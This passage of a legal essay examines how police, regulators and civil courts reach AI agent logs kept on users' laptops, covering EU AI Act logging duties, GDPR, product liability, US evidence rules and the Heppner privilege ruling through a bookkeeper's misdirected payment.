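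The recipient can usually supply the readable data instead of the key. Anyone who knowingly refuses can be imprisoned for up to two years, or up to five in cases involving national security or child indecency. If the evidence raises a real question about whether the person still had the key, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person had it.

In *R v S and A* (2008), two suspects argued that such notices forced them to incriminate themselves. The Court of Appeal disagreed, reasoning that a key exists independently of the suspect's will, like the key to a locked drawer. It accepted that knowing the key could itself be incriminating, but said a trial judge could then exclude evidence of that knowledge.

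A notice could make the bookkeeper unlock the laptop, but not the encrypted reasoning on it. Only the model provider has that key.

### Why it can matter who holds the record

American law has long protected records less when people share them with a company. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in 1970s cases about bank and telephone records, someone who voluntarily gives information to a business can't reasonably expect it to stay private from the police. Police could therefore often get such records without a warrant.

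The Court has narrowed the doctrine twice. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for long-term location records from a phone company. In June 2026 it decided *Chatrie v. United States*, in which police investigating a robbery in Virginia had obtained a geofence warrant, an order for Google to identify phones that had been near the scene. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* explains that an appeals panel had found no search because Okello Chatrie had voluntarily shared his location history with Google.

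The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling six to three that police had carried out a search when they obtained two hours of his location records. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) quotes Justice Kagan's conclusion that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "records about his cell phone's location". The Court didn't decide whether the warrant was valid. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that another federal appeals court has ruled that the Constitution forbids all geofence warrants.

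*Chatrie* concerned location records, so courts still have to decide how far it protects an agent's transcript on a provider's servers. A transcript can reveal far more about someone than two hours of location records. But people type their instructions to an agent deliberately, while a phone sends its location in the background.

Even where police need a warrant for both copies, keeping records on the laptop gives the bookkeeper some advantages. The bookkeeper may be able to refuse to unlock the laptop under the privilege against self-incrimination, but can't use that privilege to stop a provider from handing over its own records. The bookkeeper would also notice if police took the laptop, but might not learn of a secret order to the provider. A provider that gets thousands of requests has less reason than the bookkeeper to fight any one of them.

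These advantages don't always hold. EU law generally allows access to a phone company's revealing traffic and location records only for serious crime, but after *Landeck*, police can search the phone itself in a minor case. Officers who take the laptop also have every session on it and everything else the bookkeeper keeps there, whereas a provider could send them just one session.

### One payment and everyone else's papers

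American federal rules let investigators copy a whole drive and search the copy, called an image, later, because sorting thousands of files in someone's office could take weeks. The image contains everything on the drive, even though the warrant may cover only a single payment. Guttman and colleagues say that evidence managers have no tool for removing material from an image, so they can only exclude it from analysis and attach a note wherever someone might open a copy.

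In 2003, army investigators copied everything on the computers of Stavros Ganias, an accountant in Connecticut, under a warrant for records about two of his clients, and they kept the whole copy. By 2006, tax investigators suspected Ganias himself, so they got a new warrant and searched the copy for his own accounts. He had changed the originals soon after the first search, and the copied versions helped convict him of tax evasion.

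In 2014 a panel of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled that the government had kept the unrelated files unlawfully. Two years later the full court upheld the conviction because the investigators had relied on the second warrant in good faith, and it did not decide whether keeping the files was lawful. The case gives a bookkeeper good reason to worry about what happens to an image once the original inquiry ends. It also shows why investigators want to keep one, since Ganias had altered the only other copy.

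Michigan's Supreme Court set a firmer limit in *People v. Hughes* (2020). Police had copied a man's phone under a warrant about drug dealing, then searched the copy for evidence of an armed robbery. The court held that the robbery search required a second warrant.

Investigators can also come across evidence of another crime. Suppose an officer reading the mailbox search from the invoice session sees that another client pays staff in cash to avoid tax. Under the plain-view doctrine, police searching lawfully can generally seize obviously incriminating evidence. Murtuza warns that chat logs complicate this doctrine and argues that examiners must keep strictly to the warrant. The other client would usually have no right to challenge the search in an American court, because the laptop belongs to the bookkeeper.

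### Narrowing the search of the bookkeeper's laptop

Courts and police can limit a search in several ways, and each works differently on an agent's log than on a mailbox or a folder of photographs.

| Limit | What it would protect | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Only sessions from the day of the payment | Conversations from other days | It misses earlier instructions and includes old documents the agent opened that day |
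| Only sessions containing the fraudster's account number | Sessions with no link to the payment | It misses a separate session in which the bookkeeper gave standing permission to pay |
| A filter team reads the log first | Other clients' papers, from the investigators | The filter team still sees them |
| Copy only the agent's session folder | Photographs, letters and other files on the laptop | It misses deleted sessions and copies stored elsewhere |

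Limiting a warrant by date works poorly for an agent's log, because each entry is dated by when the agent read something, not when it was written. A warrant limited to 10 February would cover a five-year-old letter about another client's debts if the agent opened it that day.

A search for the account number is more precise. Software can run it across every session without showing an investigator the rest of the text. The search should find the forged email and the payment request, and the investigator could then read all the bookkeeper's messages in the session that contains them.

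A filter team is a group of officers or lawyers who don't work on the case, but review the material first and pass on only what the warrant covers. Police use such teams mostly for communications between lawyers and clients, but one could also remove other clients' wages and tax records from the invoice session. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, stopped a government filter team from reviewing a law firm's emails. The court objected that the prosecutors' own colleagues were making decisions that belonged to a judge. An independent examiner appointed by the court would avoid most of that objection, but would cost more.

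Targeted extraction, in which the examiner copies only selected files, best protects everything else on the laptop. Investigators often resist it because suspects can rename or hide files. That argument is weaker for an agent that always writes to the same folder, unless police have some evidence that the bookkeeper moved or deleted a session.

These limits work best together. For the payment, a judge could authorise the following search:

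1. The examiner copies the session folder, hashes the copy and returns the laptop.
2. Software searches the copy for the fraudster's account number and the supplier's name.
3. An independent reviewer reads the matching sessions and removes material about other clients.
4. Investigators receive the bookkeeper's messages, the forged email, the payment request and any record of approval.
5. If they find evidence of an earlier instruction or another offence, they ask the judge for permission to search further.

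If police suspect the bookkeeper of working with the forger, returning the laptop at the first step would let the bookkeeper destroy whatever the examiner hadn't copied. The judge could instead let police image the whole drive but require them to seal the image and open only the session folder. That would preserve the other files without letting investigators read them, though the bookkeeper would have to trust police not to break the seal.

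Searches for deleted sessions are the hardest to keep narrow. Once the agent software no longer lists a session, the examiner may have to look for fragments of it across the whole drive, among the remains of every other file the bookkeeper has deleted. Software can search those fragments for the account number, but someone has to read the text around each match to work out which session it came from.

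## Legal duties to keep agent logs and disclose them

If the bookkeeper deleted the session log a week after the payment, police can't seize it, and the client will want to know whether any law required the bookkeeper to keep it and what a court can do about the loss. The EU has rules on keeping AI logs, but they cover few of the agents people run on their own computers. Civil courts can require people to keep many more logs, but usually only once somebody has reason to expect a lawsuit.

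### Which agents the AI Act's logging rules cover

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says the Act's rules for AI systems apply to them, with additional requirements for agents that count as high-risk. Those additional requirements include the logging duties.

An agent can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed uses include choosing job applicants, grading exams, scoring people's creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits, but not paying a supplier's invoice. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on both kinds of high-risk system.

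The same software can therefore be subject to very different legal duties depending on what it is used for. adamleonsmith's blog post *AI Agents Under EU Law* contrasts an agent that screens CVs, which is high-risk, with one that summarises meeting notes, which only has to meet transparency rules. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the provider must assess whether its system is intended for a high-risk use. An exception covers systems that don't materially influence a decision, but according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, it is hard to use for an agent that calls tools and acts on the results by itself.

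None of the logging duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending law published by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Agent software changes so often that many products may not stay exempt for long.

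### Logs "under their control"

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people spot risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it works in use. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those systems must log when each use started and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match and who checked the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant, and the article doesn't mention prompts or reasoning.

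The Act divides the duty to keep logs between the provider, under Article 19 (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and the deployer, under Article 26 (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, requires something different. Article 21 also lets an authority access the provider's logs if it makes a reasoned request (Future of Life Institute, *Article 21*).

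All three articles apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". When an agent writes its log on the user's laptop, that condition largely determines who has a duty.

If the software maker never receives the log, it has nothing to keep under Article 19 or to show an authority under Article 21. Article 12 requires the maker to build a system that can log, but not to take a copy. A maker could therefore avoid storing users' logs by choosing a local design, but it would still have to monitor its product after release. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a longer analysis with the same title as the blog post, concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if changes in their behaviour are untraceable. A maker that sees no logs will find such changes harder to trace.

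The deployer has the only copy of the logs and must keep it. Deleting a session's logs after two months to free disk space would normally break this rule.

Encrypted reasoning does not fit this division well, because the deployer has the file and the model provider has the key. A deployer could presumably comply by leaving the encrypted blocks where they are. If an authority then asked the provider for its logs, the provider might answer that it had none. These articles do not specify whether holding the key counts as controlling the log.

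### Who must keep the bookkeeper's log

The bookkeeper is a deployer because they use the agent for work. But paying an invoice isn't a high-risk use, so Article 26 doesn't require the bookkeeper to keep the log, whatever the date of the payment. Article 19 doesn't require the software maker or model provider to keep it either. Tax and accounting laws generally require businesses to keep invoices and payment records for years, but these records show only that the money moved, not what the bookkeeper told the agent.

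The bookkeeper's legal duties change if a client asks for a shortlist of applicants for a payroll job and the bookkeeper uses an agent that its maker sells for hiring. The maker is then the provider of a high-risk system, and the bookkeeper is its deployer. If the shortlist were made on 3 January 2028, the bookkeeper would have to keep the local log for at least six months, until 3 July.

If the bookkeeper instead uses a general office agent that wasn't meant for hiring, they could have more duties. Under Article 25, a deployer who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can become its provider. The original maker must normally give the new provider documents and technical access. Under the 2026 amendments, it doesn't have to if it clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The bookkeeper could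 then be responsible, without the maker's help, for a logging system they didn't build and may not be able to change.

A household user has even fewer duties. The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal non-professional use, and Article 2(10) separately exempts people using AI in "a purely personal non-professional activity" from its obligations (Future of Life Institute, *Article 2*). Someone whose agent pays the gas bill therefore has no duty under the Act to keep any records, regardless of how much money is lost.

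The exclusion covers the user but not the company that provides the system. Suppose a parent uses a hiring agent to choose a nanny. The parent is probably exempt, and the provider must keep only the logs it controls, so nobody has to keep a log that exists only on the parent's laptop.

| Use of the agent | Provider must keep | User must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper pays an invoice | Nothing | Nothing |
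| Bookkeeper shortlists staff with a hiring agent | Any logs it controls | The local log, for at least six months |
| Household user pays a bill | Nothing | Nothing |
| Parent chooses a nanny with a hiring agent | Any logs it controls | Probably nothing |

A nanny rejected by a household's AI agent may be as badly affected as a payroll clerk rejected by a company's. *Recital 13* of the EU AI Act acknowledges that an AI system can affect people other than its deployer, but the Act gives them no right to a household's log. That seems defensible, because a rule requiring families to archive their conversations would be intrusive and almost impossible to enforce.

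### Serious incidents and the AI Office

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or property, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. They generally have 15 days to report after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident (Future of Life Institute, *Article 73*). The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer who identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities.

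Sources disagree on when incident reporting starts. The nonprofit's page gives 2 August 2026, because the July amendments postponed a different chapter of the Act. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says it starts on the later dates, in 2027 and 2028. Those dates make more sense in practice, because the postponed chapter contains the rules that define a high-risk system.

While investigating, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This could matter for agent software that deletes old logs when it updates. This duty applies to the provider, though, so whether a deployer must keep its log depends on the six-month rule.

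The misdirected payment wouldn't trigger a report, because the agent isn't high-risk and €8,400 is unlikely to count as serious harm to property. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, but they can report only the incidents they learn about.

The July amendments also gave the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, sole responsibility for many systems whose maker also built the underlying model. This includes Claude Desktop running a Claude model, but national authorities would normally oversee OpenClaw running the same model. The AI Office can order such a company to preserve data, explain its system and admit inspectors, and can impose penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company refuses an inspection.

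This power covers deployers only if they are also the provider or part of the provider's business, so the AI Office couldn't use it to obtain the bookkeeper's laptop. The office might conceivably order a company to keep data that it normally discards, but it can use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which wouldn't include helping a client sue a bookkeeper.

### Data protection law and the same log

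Under its household exemption, the GDPR doesn't apply to what an individual does with personal data in a purely personal or household activity. Someone can therefore keep an agent's log containing relatives' emails without having to answer the relatives' requests for copies. The GDPR still covers the companies that process the user's conversation with the agent.

In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the household exemption in data protection law didn't cover a woman who had published information about fellow church volunteers on a website. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held that using a home security camera that also filmed a public street wasn't a purely domestic activity. A user who posted an agent's log on a public forum to complain about a mistake could lose the exemption if the log named other people.

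The bookkeeper is using the agent for work, so the GDPR's exemption for personal or household activity doesn't apply. The GDPR bars them from keeping personal data longer than they need it, so it's hard to justify storing every client's payroll for years in case one payment goes wrong. Once a client complains, the bookkeeper has a good reason to keep the log of the relevant session, and the GDPR lets them refuse a deletion request if they need the data for a legal claim.

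A client who is an individual can ask the bookkeeper for a copy of their personal data, and the bookkeeper must normally answer within a month. The request might get the client part of the session record without a lawsuit, though the bookkeeper would have to protect other people's information. A client that is a company has no such right.

A bookkeeper who runs a client's payroll on the client's instructions is likely to be a "processor" under the GDPR, which requires their contract to let the client carry out audits. These audits are meant to check how the bookkeeper handles personal data, so they wouldn't automatically cover a careless payment. But a client could reasonably ask what the agent had read and where it had sent it. Freelancers who sign such contracts may not realise that an audit could include an agent's log.

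### Getting the log in a European lawsuit

The client would most obviously claim that the bookkeeper broke their contract or acted carelessly. The evidence the bookkeeper must produce depends on national law, and many European courts don't let one side search broadly through the other's files.

Article 145 of the French Code of Civil Procedure lets someone with a legitimate reason ask a judge to preserve or establish evidence before a lawsuit starts. The client could use this to get the session copied before anyone deletes it. In Germany, a court can order a party to produce a document that either side has relied on. If a party destroys a document to keep it from an opponent, the court may accept the opponent's account of what it contained. German courts apply the same idea to other kinds of evidence. If the bookkeeper destroyed the session to keep it from the client, the client could claim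 that the instruction said "don't bother checking", and the bookkeeper might be unable to disprove it.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) could soon change how claims against software makers work. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products and counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which would have left products launched that day outside both the old law and the new one, and the EU corrected it in May.

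The client can't use the directive to recover the €8,400 sent to a fraudster. The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death or injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally.

A household user might have a claim if an agent told to tidy a folder deleted ten years of family photographs. Under Article 9, the user would first have to give the court enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A log showing that the agent ran a delete command without asking would help. The court would then require the maker to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, such as test results, earlier complaints and the agent's standing instructions. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

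If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume that an established defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. The maker can try to disprove both presumptions. The law firm CMS describes the first presumption as a departure from current law and expects it to put more pressure on manufacturers. A court can also make a party present its evidence in an understandable form, so handing over a million lines of diagnostic data might not satisfy a disclosure order.

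A local log reduces that pressure. The maker must disclose only what it has, so the court can't presume a defect merely because the maker never received the user's session. If the maker shows that it needs the log for its defence, it can also ask the court to order the user to disclose it.

The directive has no equivalent presumption against a user who refuses to disclose the log or has deleted it, and national law decides the consequences. The user still has to prove the defect and may have destroyed the best evidence of it. A court can presume a defect when one is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a judge may be less willing to do so for a user who created the difficulty. A user whose app deleted the log automatically would have a much better argument for the presumption.

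If the user sued the model provider and supplied the encrypted reasoning, they could argue that the readable version was now at the provider's disposal. That would be a sensible reading of the directive, since the provider could produce the evidence with little effort, but no court has yet had to decide it.

Users generally have three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A deployer who keeps logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum could easily delete them before a claim arrives.

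### Lost evidence in American courts

In the United States, people must preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit. The duty has no household exemption, so it would apply to a parent with a laptop as well as to a bank, although a judge would expect more of the bank.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what federal courts can do when someone loses electronic evidence. A judge asks whether the person should have preserved it, whether they failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and whether the other side can get the information elsewhere. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. To impose the most severe penalties, the judge must find that the person intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. The judge can then tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable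 to that person, dismiss the case or enter judgment against them.

Suppose the bookkeeper's case were in an American federal court. The agent paid the fraudster on 10 February, and the client's lawyer wrote on 1 March.

| What happened to the session | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The bookkeeper deleted it on 15 February, before anyone suspected fraud | No sanction, because there was no duty to preserve it yet |
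| The app removed it on 12 March under a 30-day setting the bookkeeper forgot about | Limited measures, such as letting the client present evidence about the loss |
| The bookkeeper deleted it on 2 March to hide the instruction | Possibly an instruction to the jury, or judgment for the client |
| The bookkeeper deleted it, but a full copy survives elsewhere | No sanction under Rule 37(e), because the client can get the copy |

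The duty can start before the date of the lawyer's letter. A bookkeeper who discovers on 20 February that a client's money has gone to a criminal can probably foresee a claim that day.

Automatic deletion is a poor excuse for losing records once there is a duty to preserve evidence. During litigation over its app store, Google left employees to decide whether to save internal chats that were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats, and the jury in Epic Games's case was told it could infer that the missing ones were unfavourable to Google. People who switch an agent to a mode that saves nothing after a dispute begins could face a similar argument.

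Rule 37(e) covers evidence that someone had and lost. It doesn't require anyone to create a record, so if the bookkeeper had always used an agent without a log, the client couldn't complain under the rule that no log existed.

### Heppner and privilege

A log can also contain questions the user asked about the dispute itself. In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers for the purpose of legal advice, and a separate rule protects "work product", meaning material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York decided whether either protects a defendant's conversations with an AI model.

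Bradley Heppner, a company executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after he learned that he was a target of the investigation. His lawyers hadn't asked him to. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home in November 2025. Heppner later shared their contents with his lawyers and claimed that the documents were privileged. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim on several grounds, and a fully local model would change only some of them.

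| Rakoff's reasoning | Would a fully local model change it? |
|---|---|
| Claude isn't a lawyer | No |
| Anthropic's privacy policy let it collect the conversations, train on them and disclose them to others | Yes, because no company receives them |
| Heppner used Claude on his own initiative, so what mattered was whether he meant to get legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any | Probably not |
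| His lawyers neither prepared nor requested the documents, which didn't reflect their strategy | No |
| He gave up any privilege in his lawyers' information by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic | Probably |

Rakoff considered the lack of a lawyer enough to defeat the privilege claim, so using a local model might well have made no difference. But he also distinguished Heppner's documents from confidential notes that a client writes for a lawyer, because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third party. Someone who used a model running entirely on their laptop could argue that they had shared nothing and were just writing notes with a more elaborate program. That argument would be strongest if they wrote the notes for a lawyer and then sent them to that lawyer.

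Keeping the log on the laptop wouldn't achieve this if the model is remote, because the conversation still leaves the device. Zero data retention would help somewhat, since Rakoff relied on what Anthropic's policy allowed the company to do with the data. The AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* suggests that courts may treat business products with confidentiality promises differently. Rakoff also accepted that the result might arguably have differed if a lawyer had directed the client to use the model. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* (2026) regards this as the more interesting part of the opinion.

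Lawyers disagree about the ruling in *United States v. Heppner*. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) says it applied ordinary principles and didn't make every use of AI a waiver of privilege. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call the ruling flawed and worry that it threatens the access to legal services that AI tools can provide. They ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would keep the privilege. Judge Rakoff's view of work product is also open to challenge. He disagreed with an earlier decision from his own district, and another federal court protected AI-assisted work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco*.

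The bookkeeper's instruction to pay the invoice wouldn't be privileged under any of these views, because it was ordinary work. But if the bookkeeper later asked something such as "Could I be liable for not phoning the supplier?" in the same session, that question could reach the client along with the payment record.

### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court can preserve records much more easily when one company holds them than when they stay on users' devices. For example, The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI over its use of their articles and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete.

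The order affected millions of people who were not part of the lawsuit. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises, but a district judge upheld it. The general duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, though OpenAI had to keep those already saved under the order.

The order didn't cover business customers with zero data retention, so it wouldn't have applied to the bookkeeper's conversations. OpenAI also couldn't have preserved conversations with models running only on users' computers. To get those, the publishers would have needed to identify the users and seek the records from each of them.

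The publishers later obtained an order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order too in January 2026. Rakoff cited this ruling for the view that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats they voluntarily disclosed to an AI company that retains them. Removing identifying details and limiting who could read the sample gave users some protection, but they had no practical chance to remove an embarrassing conversation before it was handed over. Someone with a local log could at least ask a judge to narrow the request before disclosing it.

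### American state laws and Asian rules

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It mainly covers catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law requires users to keep logs or developers to collect them from users' devices.

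Illinois's SB 315 will require large AI developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor would examine the developer, not a dispute over a freelancer's payment.

In January 2026, Singapore published a governance framework specifically for AI agents. It recommends that organisations limit what their agents can do, keep people accountable and monitor agents in use. The framework is voluntary, so a client couldn't rely on it alone to demand a log.

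China's binding rules on logs were not written for a personal agent's reasoning. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 also require a service to keep certain logs for six months if it supplies AI-generated content without a visible label at a user's request. These duties suit online services, which can keep records on their own servers, but are poorly suited to a model and log that exist only on one person's laptop.
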